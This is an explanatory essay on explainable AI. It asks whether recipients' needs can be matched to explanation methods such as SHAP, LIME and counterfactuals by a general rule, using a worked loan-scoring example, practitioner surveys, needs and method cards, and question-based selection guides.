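# Matching what people need explained to explanation methods for AI: whether a general mapping exists and what to record for each use case

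## Recipients, needs and explanation methods

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model gives the outputs it does. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online platforms rely on models that learn patterns from past data, and many of those models are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many methods for explaining these "black boxes", at least in part. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws on 30 published surveys that together cover more than 100 explanation algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appear in fewer than five of those surveys, so there is no short, agreed list to choose from.

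Organisations still have to choose an explanation method, and the people who ask for explanations want different things from them. It is disputed whether a general rule could match a person's needs to a suitable method in any organisation. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) doubt that such a rule exists and recommend a new written analysis for each use case, meaning one model doing one job in one organisation for known recipients.

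They also use separate vocabularies for needs and method properties. A need is what the recipient must learn from an explanation or be able to do with it, along with any limits on the explanation, such as privacy, time or difficulty. A method property is a feature of the explanation method or its output that one can describe without mentioning a recipient, such as how long the computation takes.

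### Who receives explanations

Much of the early evidence about recipients comes from interviews. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations had used them.

The data scientists mostly wanted help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features (model inputs such as income or age) they could safely drop. One wondered whether five features might do as well as sixty. Several also wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the data the model had learned from, and wanted to know whether the drifting features mattered.

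Decision-makers, such as loan officers and content moderators, receive a model's output and have to act on it. They are concerned with the individual case and whether to rely on the output or override it. They may know their own field very well but very little about machine learning.

People affected by a decision also need explanations. An applicant turned down by a bank wants a reason, and may well want a way to get a different answer next time or grounds to contest the decision. One company told Bhatt and colleagues that it had to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to respond to complaints. European law adds some pressure to explain, since the General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

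Auditors want evidence that a model is sound. In financial firms, internal risk and legal teams review the models that data scientists build, checking, among other things, whether small changes to the inputs cause unexpectedly large jumps in the output. Regulators may demand explanations for the public or for themselves, so they need to know which methods are feasible. Executives sometimes ask for explanations because the company has published principles that promise them. In a few organisations, providing explanations had become a formality.

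ISO/IEC's draft technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) has a more detailed list of recipients, with separate entries for platform providers, system integrators, data providers and evaluators, as well as users, developers, auditors and "AI subjects".

A job title only partly shows what someone needs explained, though. Vlases and Morrison (2026) point out in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that two people can look at the same input and output, ask the same question, and still want the answer for different reasons. The practical limits on explanations also vary. An insurer in the 2019 interviews had to give up on showing customers one kind of explanation because it took too long to compute, and some organisations worried that explanations might let outsiders reconstruct private data from the model.

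### The main families of method

A local explanation concerns one output, such as a single refusal, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Separately, post-hoc methods explain a model after training, whereas some models are simple enough for people to read directly.

Feature attribution, the most widely used family of methods, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing winnings fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Each feature's share is the change it makes to the output when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical tools approximate the values.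 LIME, the other well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's weights are the attributions.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the usual formulation, the method takes an input x, a model f and a distance measure d, and searches for the point c closest to x under d for which f(c) differs from f(x). Whoever sets up the search can forbid changes to certain features. One organisation in the interviews hoped to use counterfactuals to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, and explain how to correct them.

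Example-based methods explain an output using other cases. Some retrieve the past cases most similar to the one in question, and others estimate which training examples most influenced the output. These can be different cases. The insurer that gave up because the influence calculation was too slow had wanted to show drivers how it priced people like them. When it let the calculation finish, the most influential drivers were outliers who did not resemble other drivers.

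A surrogate is a small set of rules or a decision tree trained to imitate a black-box model in a form people can read. A tree can also make the predictions itself, in which case it is readable by design and needs no surrogate. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible. They add that for many modern models, including large language models, nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

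### A loan application

A small invented case shows how far apart these answers can be. A bank scores loan applications with the formula

Score = 2 × income − debts − 3 × missed payments

where money is in units of 10,000 euros, and it approves any application that scores 5 or more. An applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 8 − 2 − 3 = 3, and the bank refuses.

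Suppose the applicant asks what counted against the application. Feature attribution needs a baseline, and a natural choice is the average applicant. At this bank, that applicant earns 50,000 euros, owes 10,000, has never missed a payment and scores 9. Because the score is a weighted sum, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

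| | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Debts | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Score | | 3 | 9 | −6 |

The three attributions add up to −6, the gap between 9 and 3. The missed payment is the largest factor, and the applicant can't undo it. Debts are the smallest factor, yet if the applicant clears them, the score becomes 8 − 0 − 3 = 5 and the bank approves.

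The attribution for debts is accurate, but it compares the applicant with an average applicant who still owes 10,000 euros. Paying off all the debts goes further and raises the score by two points instead of one. An applicant who took the −1 as the most that debts could contribute would expect a score of only 4 after paying them off, and would wrongly conclude that doing so was pointless. Even in this very simple model, "What mattered?" and "What can I change?" have different correct answers. Vlases and Morrison make the general point that a person seeking recourse does best with a counterfactual that changes only a few features, while someone trying to learn about a domain may do better with a global explanation.

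Which counterfactual to show depends on what this applicant can actually do, and the formula contains nothing about that. Earning another 10,000 euros would also bring the score to 5. In the formula's units, that is a change of one, while clearing the debts is a change of two, so a search for the nearest change would not return clearing the debts. It might equally return "no missed payment", which is also one unit away and gives a score of 6, but would not help the applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a counterfactual matches the model perfectly but is useless because it changes a person's age or race.

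The simplest form of LIME, which fits a straight line to the score, would produce yet another set of numbers, the weights 2, −1 and −3. These describe how the score responds to each feature and don't compare the applicant with others. An auditor might well prefer them, but could also just read this bank's formula, which is a complete global explanation.

### Fidelity, stability and sparsity

Nobody can check an explanation of a black box by hand the way anyone can with a formula this short, so researchers describe explanations by properties they can test or measure.

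Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The surrogate rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" agrees with the bank's model about the applicant above, but it fails for someone who earns 60,000 euros, has no debts and has missed one payment, because that person scores 9. Agreement on one case therefore doesn't show that a rule describes the model well. Fidelity is also difficult to measure, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some of the standard tests and fail others.

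Stability has two senses, so it helps to specify which one is meant. An explanation can be stable in that it changes little when the input changes slightly. If the applicant earned 1,000 euros more, the attribution for income would move from −2 to −1.8, which seems about right. It can also be stable in that it changes little when someone reruns the method on the same input. LIME can do badly on this second kind of stability because it draws its altered copies at random. One organisation that supplies explanations to lenders told Bhatt and colleagues that LIME's results often went against human intuition, and later research traced LIME's fragility partly to the random sampling.

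Sparsity is how few elements an explanation contains. "Clear your debts" has one, the attribution table has three, and an explanation of a model with sixty features could have sixty. Shortening an explanation leaves out information. If the bank reported only the missed payment, for example, it would explain only three of the six points that separate the applicant from the average.

### How practitioners choose

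The 2019 interviews give the earliest detailed picture of how organisations used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common choice, and Shapley values were its most common form. The people who looked at the results were overwhelmingly machine learning engineers, who used them as a sanity check before a model went live. Explanations rarely reached the public. Bhatt and colleagues attributed this partly to slow computation and explanations that experts found implausible, and partly to organisations having no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. Vermeire and colleagues described the practice as ad hoc. The interviews are now several years old, and the sample was largely made up of members of one non-profit, the Partnership on AI.

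Explainability methods have since become routine in at least one industry. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method. Feature importance was used by 72% of firms and SHAP by 64%, and over half used three or more methods. These figures don't show why firms chose the methods or who reads the output.

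Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project why they chose them, allowing several reasons each. Eighteen said the method was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen that it was popular, and only ten that it was backed by rigorous research. Eight had not known which method to choose. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, across sixteen techniques, and fifteen did not know how to check the quality of the explanations. About three quarters nonetheless said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

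The sample is small and drawn heavily from universities, with only six respondents from industry, so it is weak evidence about companies. It may also have attracted people who already liked the tools. Still, if researchers choose by convenience and reputation, busy product teams are probably not much more careful. Another nine respondents had worked only with models readable by design, and six of them cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice.

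In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language applications. Of these, 73% reported low satisfaction with the explanation methods they had. They mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how companies handle fairness, explainability and related concerns. They conclude that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but that a gap remains in fitting them to particular applications and domains.

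*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct account of how practitioners choose an explanation method. It draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, most of them German. Data scientists could use SHAP and LIME for technical and legal recipients, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 practitioners said that communicating with non-technical people was difficult, and seven complained that the field lacks standard approaches. One data scientist said that no universal best practice exists and that the decision often has to be made case by case, according to what is feasible and what people can use.

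## The case against a general mapping, and for describing needs and methods separately

The data scientist who said that no universal best practice exists was speaking from experience, whereas Vermeire and colleagues base their doubts about a general mapping on reasoning and brief examples. Their short workshop paper describes work in progress and contains no experiment or formal proof. Three of its five authors worked at the insurer AXA.

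### Why needs don't translate directly into properties

Recipients describe their needs in terms of their own work or lives. A loan officer might want to know whether to overrule a refusal, with two minutes to decide. Developers describe explanation methods in technical terms, such as whether the search for an explanation is exact or approximate. Someone has to translate between the two, and Vermeire and colleagues found no published instructions for doing it. Research on collecting needs mostly ignored the properties of methods, and frameworks for choosing a method mentioned the matching step without explaining how to do it.

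One property can also serve several needs, and one need can depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, observe that a short explanation avoids overwhelming its recipient and also reveals less about the model. A short explanation therefore serves both a hurried applicant and a bank that wants to protect its scoring formula.

Sparsity alone does not protect the formula, though. If a model relies on sharp cut-offs, a counterfactual is likely to reveal them, because it gives a point at which the output changes. If a model classifies applicants by comparing them with their nearest neighbours in the training data, an explanation can expose other customers' records. The leak depends on both the method and the model, so it can't be predicted from a description of the method alone.

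Some of the most common words for needs are also ambiguous. "Privacy" might mean hiding the model's reasoning, particular people's records or particular features. A bank could publish its formula but refuse to show one customer another's records, while a fraud team might share old cases with an auditor but not reveal which features trigger an alert. "Complexity" can refer to an explanation's length, its format or the features in it. A one-line explanation is still hard to follow if it uses a feature like the squared sum of a room's temperature and height, an example from Sokol and Flach. A method described as having "low complexity" might therefore suit one recipient and baffle another.

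### Templates that mix needs with properties

Researchers had already tried to describe explanation methods using standard forms. In *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (2019), Hall, Harborne and colleagues from Airbus, Cardiff and IBM set out five steps for developing an explainable system and applied them in an industrial case. Their form for describing methods includes effectiveness, versatility, constraints and "personal considerations".

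Sokol and Flach's fact sheet has 36 items in five dimensions. The functional items are mostly technical, such as the types of model and data that a method accepts. The operational items cover how people use the method, including its intended audience. The usability items describe what makes an explanation good for the person receiving it. The last two dimensions are safety, which includes information leaks, and validation of the method.

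Vermeire and colleagues object that both forms put recipients' needs into the description of a method. For example, one of the usability items is coherence, meaning that an explanation fits what the recipient already believes. Sokol and Flach themselves point out that without a picture of those beliefs, an explanation has nothing to be coherent with. Someone completing the sheet for SHAP has no particular recipient in mind. They can write something vague about recipients in general, which won't help anyone choose a method, or they can complete the sheet for loan applicants at one bank, in which case the next organisation has to start again. A fixed list of needs will also miss any that its creators didn't think of.

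The objection is fair for coherence, but the usability dimension also includes soundness and parsimony. These are close to fidelity and sparsity, and one can measure them without knowing the recipient. Vermeire and colleagues keep both on their own form.

Sokol and Flach also acknowledge how much depends on the application. They cite advice from Kulesza and colleagues to prioritize completeness (how well an explanation carries over to other cases) over soundness when the two conflict, and a reply from Eiband and colleagues that the right order depends largely on the application domain.

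### The method card and the needs card

Vermeire and colleagues propose two separate documents instead. The method card, which they call an ID card, describes one explanation method along four dimensions and leaves out the needs it might serve.

Compatibility properties determine whether a method can work for a given use case. They include the type of learning problem, the data and features the method accepts, and whether it works with any model or only certain kinds. They also include whether it explains a single output or the whole model, whether it is post-hoc, and whether it needs access to the training data.

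Explanation properties describe what a method produces. An explanation can associate inputs with outputs (as feature attribution does), draw a contrast (as a counterfactual does), or lay out a causal mechanism. The card also records the medium, such as text or a chart, and whether the explanation uses the model's original features or translates them into something else. LIME, for instance, can explain an image classifier using patches of the picture instead of single pixels.

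Method usage is the practical part, covering where to find the code, what to put in and what comes out.

Process properties concern how the method arrives at an explanation, including things a recipient would never notice by looking at the explanation. They include fidelity, sparsity and the amount of computation required. They also include optimality (whether the method finds its explanation exactly or by a shortcut), coverage (whether it guarantees an explanation), plausibility (whether its explanations stay close to realistic data) and interactiveness (how far the recipient can steer it). The card separates two senses of stability, using "stability" for how far the result depends on chance and "consistency" for how far similar inputs get similar explanations.

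The needs card describes one recipient in one use case, again in four dimensions. The use case context covers the business process, the model's role in it, and the model's type, inputs and outputs. The stakeholder dimension covers the recipient's job and their knowledge of machine learning and the relevant field.

The third dimension, stakeholder needs, includes the information the recipient wants and the language of the explanation, meaning its format, how fine-grained its features should be and whether it may omit some of them. It also includes truthfulness to the model, which is how much approximation the recipient can accept, and faithfulness to the real world, which is whether suggested actions must be feasible and example cases realistic.

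The last dimension is constraints, which cover how soon the recipient needs the explanation, how difficult it can be, what the organisation must not disclose, and how far explanations may differ between cases, between models or over time. A completed card for the refused loan applicant might describe someone who knows nothing about machine learning, wants to know how to get a different answer, needs steps that a person can take, and must not see other customers' files.

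Researchers would complete a method card once, from papers, code and their own experiments, and any organisation could then reuse it. An expert on explanation methods would complete a needs card for each use case, with help from the recipient and the people who built the model. Vermeire and colleagues compiled the needs card from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They then tried it on actual use cases, along with a questionnaire for gathering the answers, and revised both.

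Separate cards for needs and methods are meant to discourage oversimplification. If a method's description included "good for privacy", a busy data scientist could tick off the privacy need without checking further. With separate cards, the same person finds "do not show other customers' records" on one and "needs training data" on the other, and has to work out whether the two conflict and write down the reasoning. They may not conflict, since a method can use training data without displaying it.

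Describing needs and methods separately also has a drawback. Sokol and Flach's fact sheet has an item for information that an explanation might leak, but the method card has no equivalent. The expert has to infer the risk from other entries and could easily miss it when in a hurry.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025, separates needs from methods in a similar way. Clause 8, a taxonomy of properties, has one part for "properties of explanation needs" and others for forms of explanation, technical approaches and technical constraints. The properties of needs include the audience's expertise, the activity people want the explanation for, and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. The forms range from numbers and text to interactive tools. The technical constraints are how widely a method applies, how much access to the model it requires and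 what it needs for display.

Despite this separation, the stated scope of the ISO/IEC specification includes guidance on which approaches apply to which objectives, and its opening clauses already do some rough matching. For example, a developer gets more from an explanation that refers to the system's own characteristics, while an end user gets more from one about things that person can understand and control. According to the same clauses, the right approach also depends on the context and the recipient. Accepting the case for separate cards therefore does not rule out a general mapping, and anyone building one would need separate lists of needs and methods to connect.

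### What depends on the recipient and the setting

A stronger reason for doubt is that the same explanation can affect people quite differently. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) propose a model in which an explanation method serves a need only through the recipient's understanding. The method provides information, the information helps the recipient understand the system, and that understanding affects how far the need is met.

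Context affects both of the later steps. The same technical detail may help an expert developer understand but confuse a novice. The same level of understanding may be enough for a trivial choice but too little for a high-stakes one.

Langer and colleagues distinguish between being able to tell whether a system has some desirable quality and the system actually having it. An explanation may help a regulator assess a hiring model by showing that it is unfair, but the model is still unfair. Trust is a harder case, because people who understand a system better can better judge whether to rely on it, but may trust it less because they now know its faults. A table listing a method as "good for trust" would leave out whether the organisation wanted better judgement or more confidence.

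Needs can also conflict. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated personnel selection system made participants see it as more transparent but accept it less. That result might please a regulator but not the company using the system. Langer and colleagues call for evaluating such conflicts case by case. They also consider it impossible to anticipate every influence of context without knowing the specific situation.

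Much of this is still theory. Langer and colleagues drew a list of 29 needs from more than 100 publications, most of which merely asserted that explanations would help to meet those needs. They also don't reject matching. They suggest that people affected by decisions will tend to care about fairness to individuals, which calls for local explanations. Regulators may care about fairness overall, which calls for global ones. They leave a fuller matching to future research.

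Needs are also rarely met completely. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, group explainability with qualities such as security and ease of use, which software engineers distinguish from a system's functions. According to Vermeire and colleagues, the idea is to "satisfice" such needs, or meet them well enough, rather than in full. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, add that a system is explainable only in certain aspects and to certain groups.

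Köhl and colleagues proposed Softgoal Interdependency Graphs to keep track of the compromises. These diagrams show how goals that have no clear-cut test for whether they are met help or hinder one another. According to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), the graphs are meant to minimise conflicts between explainability and other requirements.

If needs compete, a rule for choosing methods has to specify how much of one need to give up for another. A bank might accept a cruder explanation for an applicant because it fits in a sentence, but reject it for an auditor. A rule could weigh needs this way, but someone would have to know or find out the right weights for each recipient.

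*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a requirements engineering study that draws on work at Daimler Truck, provides some evidence that translating explainability needs is hard in practice. Participants wrote down needs in structured sentences, use case diagrams and softgoal graphs. With all three techniques, they had trouble turning the needs into precise, testable specifications. The graphs helped them reason about trade-offs, but they found the graphs complex and hard to manage without a stable understanding of the system. The study is much weaker evidence that the result differs from one use case to the next, since a translation can be difficult every time and still produce the same result.

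### Can anyone list the context in advance?

A general mapping between needs and properties can exist even if each need matches several properties and each property matches several needs. Doctors, for example, use reference books that connect illnesses to medicines, although many illnesses have several treatments and many medicines treat several illnesses. If the same properties help to meet a given need in every use case, one could list the recipient's needs, look up the relevant properties and search for methods that have them. This procedure fails if the same need calls for different properties in different use cases.

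The privacy example may show only that the word "privacy" is too broad, although it looks like such a change. Vermeire and colleagues' questionnaire has separate questions about features, the model's logic and other people's records. If a bank specifies that nobody may see other customers' records, a method that displays past cases is unsuitable, and it is equally unsuitable for a hospital with the same restriction on patients' records. Much of the apparent variation disappears when people describe the need more precisely.

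A rule for choosing methods could also take the context as an input. It would then be a function f(n, c) rather than f(n), where n is the need and c describes the recipient, the model and the setting. This would still be a general mapping, because the same function would apply in every use case. The examples that Vermeire and colleagues give are good evidence against f(n). To rule out f(n, c), they would need to show that nobody can write down in advance everything that belongs in c.

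Langer and colleagues argue for that stronger claim, discussing influences such as stakes, time pressure, workload, stress, personality and the presence of other people. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) also lists mood. No practical form will capture all of these influences, but a rule for choosing methods needs only those that would change the choice. A bad mood, for example, may make a refusal letter harder to take in without making SHAP a better choice than a counterfactual. By contrast with Langer and colleagues, Patel proposes a framework for generating context-dependent requirements in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (2026), assuming that people can handle at least part of the context systematically. Choosing a method from those requirements would still take further work.

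The needs card poses a problem for its designers. Suppose two organisations fill it in identically. If the same methods suit both, and this holds for every such pair, then a general mapping from completed cards to methods exists, even if nobody has written it down. If different methods suit them, the card omits something important. Vermeire and colleagues would probably choose the second answer, since they say the card needs further revision. Their doubt about a general mapping then amounts to a prediction that no revision will make the card complete enough.

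An experiment could test this by giving several experts the same completed cards, seeing whether they choose the same methods, and then checking the choices with recipients. In 2021, Vermeire and colleagues were interviewing people involved in real use cases and planned something like the last step, in which they would propose methods for each case and discuss them with the recipient. Their 2021 paper reports no results from the interviews or these discussions, so it doesn't test the prediction.

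Even a complete card might not lead to a usable rule. Twenty yes-or-no entries allow more than a million different cards. Twenty short rules would cover them all if each entry had a separate effect, but Langer and colleagues give reasons to expect that entries interact. Detail may help experts and hinder novices, but under time pressure too much of it plausibly helps neither group. A rule about expertise then needs an exception for time, and perhaps another for stakes. With enough exceptions, analysing the single case may well be quicker than maintaining the rule. This seems a better argument for per-use-case analysis than the claim that no rule could exist.

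### Where the two cards correspond

Vermeire and colleagues describe needs and properties as completely different in nature, but several entries on their cards are closely related. They don't pair these entries, but their definitions support the following matches.

| Needs card | Method card | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness to the model | Fidelity | Close |
| Similar explanations for similar cases | Consistency | Close |
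| Time available | Computing cost | Close |
| Realistic example cases | Plausibility | Close |
| Preferred format | Medium | Close |
| Difficulty the recipient can handle | Sparsity, medium and type of features | Loose |
| Information to keep private | Type of explanation, outputs | Loose |
| Similar explanations when the model changes | No entry | None |
| Feasible actions | No entry | None |

For the close matches, the needs card records the level a recipient requires and the method card records the level a method achieves, so a general rule could compare them. The gap in the second-to-last row comes from the design of the method card and is fixable. Sokol and Flach's definition of consistency includes comparable explanations across different models and training runs, but the method card covers only similar inputs. A bank that retrains its model every month would want the wider definition.

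Even when a need and a method closely match, comparing them requires a common scale. An auditor might accept a small approximation, and a method card might list 94% agreement between a surrogate and the model on test cases. Whether that is close enough depends on which cases make up the other 6%. If they include most of the model's refusals, the surrogate is useless for an audit of refusals. The numbers on a method card may also come from a different model or dataset than the one being audited.

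Feasible actions have no counterpart because they depend on the applicant. The bank has to find out for each applicant which changes a counterfactual search should exclude.

### Ruling methods out

It is much easier to state a general rule for rejecting methods than for choosing one. Let M be the set of available methods and u a use case with certain technical conditions. The methods that remain are

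M(u) = {m in M : m meets every condition of u}

Failing a single condition rules out a method, however good it is otherwise. Nobody has to weigh one need against another, and the rule works the same way in a bank, a hospital or a court.

Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from a supplier that returns scores but keeps the model's internals and training data secret. The bank then can't use methods that read a neural network's internals or trace a score back to influential training examples. The applicant wants one refusal explained, which rules out a ranking of features for the model as a whole. The bank won't show anyone another customer's file, so it can't display similar past applications. It can still use versions of SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search that need only the model's scores and some of the bank's own applicant data for comparison.

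No similar check can show which of the three is best. A counterfactual seems to fit the applicant's question, but the bank might not know whether the applicant can pay off the debts.

Even rejecting a method takes some judgement, because people have to decide which conditions are fixed. An explanation that takes an hour to compute is no use on a web page but may be fine in a letter. A counterfactual that would reveal a bank's exact cut-off might become acceptable if the bank gives a general direction, such as "slightly more", in place of a precise value, as Sokol and Flach suggest. The applicant then gets a less useful answer, and the bank has to decide whether secrecy justifies that.

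Compatibility checks are also least effective on some of the most popular methods. Model-agnostic methods, including the general forms of SHAP and LIME, work with almost any model, so they pass most checks whether or not their output suits the recipient.

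## Mapping from recipients' questions and purposes

After its compatibility checks, the bank that bought its scoring model can still choose between SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search. The refused applicant's question might determine which one to use. An attribution answers "What counted against me?", while a counterfactual answers "What would get me approved?" If people ask only a few kinds of question about models, and each kind has a suitable family of methods, one short table could serve banks, hospitals and courts.

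Mapping from questions is probably the strongest argument for a general mapping, because it avoids much of the trouble with context. Stakes, time pressure and expertise all affect what people want to know. A rule based on job titles requires predicting their combined effect, while a rule based on questions can be applied once the person has asked. It also works better for people who have several roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which recipients did not always fall into clearly distinct groups. This overlap is a problem for a table with separate rows for developers and managers, but not for a table of questions.

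### Nine kinds of question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a widely cited list of recipients' questions, the XAI question bank. They grouped existing explanation methods by the kind of answer a recipient sees, then worked out which questions each group could answer. Some question categories, such as "Why?" and "What if?", came from earlier research on devices that react to their surroundings. Three more categories cover a model's data, output and performance, for a total of nine.

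They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Each person listed the questions that users would ask before going through the categories. Of the 170 questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to generalise, such as a request for the summary of an article. Excluding those 22, the categories covered 84% of the 148 questions left. The other 24 needed new headings, including how the system changes over time and what other people's experiences with it have been.

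That share is high for a list built largely from technical literature, and it is good evidence that the same questions come up across products. However, the designers were speaking for their users, all worked for one company, and raised some of the 170 questions after seeing the categories.

In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a guide that matches each question category to explanations and example methods. The table below gives six of the guide's nine rows, with the questions reworded for use at a bank.

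| Category | Question at the bank | What to show | Example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global how | How does the model score people? | Overall feature weights, rules or a decision tree | Global feature importance, surrogate tree |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Features behind this output, or similar cases with the same output | SHAP, LIME, ProtoDash |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | Changes needed for approval, or typical approved cases | CEM, ProtoDash |
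| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Features that could alter the output if they changed | CEM, DiCE |
| How to still be this | What can change without my losing approval? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same output | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | What if I earned more? | How the output moves with that feature | Partial dependence plot |

ProtoDash selects representative examples. CEM, the Contrastive Explanations Method, finds which features are just enough to keep an output the same and which changes would alter it. DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals, and Anchors looks for if-then rules that keep an output the same. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies. For the other three categories (data, output and performance), the guide mostly suggests documents and standard accuracy figures, so a third of the questions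 in the bank hardly need an explanation method.

The rows overlap a good deal, and CEM appears in three of them. The "Why" row offers both attributions and examples, and the right choice between them can depend on how users work. In the 2020 interviews, a designer of tools for analysing natural resources said that users already reasoned by analogy, so similar cases would help them more than a list of features.

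People also ask one question when they mean another. A practitioner who worked on a sales tool complained that LIME would give a garment's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects, when she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. LIME had answered "Why?", but she needed an answer to "Why not?" or "What if?". Vlases and Morrison cite a 2023 study by Sipos and colleagues in which people using the question bank found some of its questions hard to tell apart.

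Liao and colleagues described their 2020 table of questions and methods as "perhaps over-simplified". They identified five factors that affect which questions people ask: their motivation, the point at which they are using the system, the type of algorithm or data, the decision at hand, and the kind of user. They did not turn these factors into a rule for predicting questions, so even if the step from question to method family is general, someone still has to collect the questions for each use case. The list of question categories is also incomplete. When a team applied it to a crime analytics system whose users set up their own models, the team found new categories, such as what data a model could handle.

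Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to match questions to explanation methods. They write E for the set of available methods and E*(ω) for those that would resolve a person's uncertainty ω, which includes why the person wants to know. The "selection problem" arises when the chosen method lies outside E*(ω). In their medical imaging example, a user types a question in ordinary language, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matches it to a category and passes it to one of four explanation tools.

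They have not yet compared this with letting users choose for themselves. The language model also receives only the wording of the question, which may not show why the user is asking. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the model could first ask about the user's goal. That would probably help, but the system would then gather information about the individual case before choosing, much as an expert with a needs card does.

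### One path through IBM's decision tree

Another kind of general mapping is based on the form of the explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, an open-source IBM toolkit with eight explanation methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. In one of the paper's worked examples, a bank has rejected a loan application from a man called Bob, who wants to know why and what he could do to get a different decision.

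The first choice is between a static explanation and an interactive one that the recipient can question further, and Bob's path takes the static branch. The next choice is between explaining the data and explaining the model, and Bob wants to know about the model. He is asking about his own case, so the path takes the local branch instead of the global one. It then goes to post-hoc methods because the bank already has its model. The last choice is between an explanation based on features and one based on sample cases. Bob wants an explanation based on his own profile, so the path takes the features branch, which leads to CEM.

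A loan officer checking an approval follows the same path until the last step, where choosing samples leads to ProtoDash. An executive who wants assurance about the whole model takes the global branch to ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to improve a simpler, readable model. Arya and colleagues expect that a data scientist would usually make these choices for the recipient.

The tree is quick to use, and its questions have fairly clear answers. But Arya and colleagues place SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations on the same branch as CEM. Bob gets a contrastive explanation because that is what the toolkit had on that branch. If the toolkit had offered only SHAP there, the same answers would have led to an attribution, which wouldn't tell him what to change. The question guide handles this better because it puts "Why?" and "How to be that?" in separate rows.

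The tree also doesn't account for how much access the bank has to the model. The toolkit's version of CEM needs the model's internals, so the bank with the bought-in model couldn't use it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) classifies methods by their scope, the aspect of the model they explain, the resources they need to run, and the access they need. Checking the access needed would catch this problem. Some of the tree's endpoints have only a question mark because the toolkit had no suitable method. Arya and colleagues did not claim that their scheme was perfect or complete.

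### An explicit mapping function

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) tries to provide a complete mapping from users' needs to explanations. Its "mapping function" takes the user, the user's goal and the data format, and returns suitable properties, methods and ways of presenting the explanation. The paper bases this function on a literature review and has no participants or experiments of its own.

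The first of its two main tables maps users and goals to properties. The table has three groups of users: "stakeholders" (organisations such as banks and hospitals), experts and non-experts. Its seven goals include debugging, removing bias, meeting legal requirements and "intervention", which means changing an outcome. The properties include sparsity, running time and plausibility, which means that an explanation should only suggest changes a person could make.

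Some of the reasoning behind the entries is persuasive. Non-experts who want to change an outcome need short explanations quickly, while experts who are debugging may learn more from long ones. Hashemi and colleagues imagine a heart patient who is given a counterfactual that involves changing ten features, eight of them related to work. It would be poor advice for the patient, but it could show a developer that the model gives too much weight to people's jobs.

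Most of the table makes no such distinctions. It lists the same six properties for ten of the 14 combinations of user and goal that have entries. Every user group gets all six for trust, moral values and legal requirements, so the table can't help an organisation decide which property to give up if it has to.

The second table covers ten methods, including counterfactuals, LIME, SHAP and several designed mainly for images. It highlights a main user for each method, but it lists all three user groups for every method and the same six goals for nine of the ten. Under this table, all ten methods qualify for a non-expert with tabular data who wants to change an outcome, such as a refused loan applicant. They include LIME and SHAP, although the accompanying text says that LIME doesn't show which features to change or by how much, and that intervention is not a viable use of SHAP.

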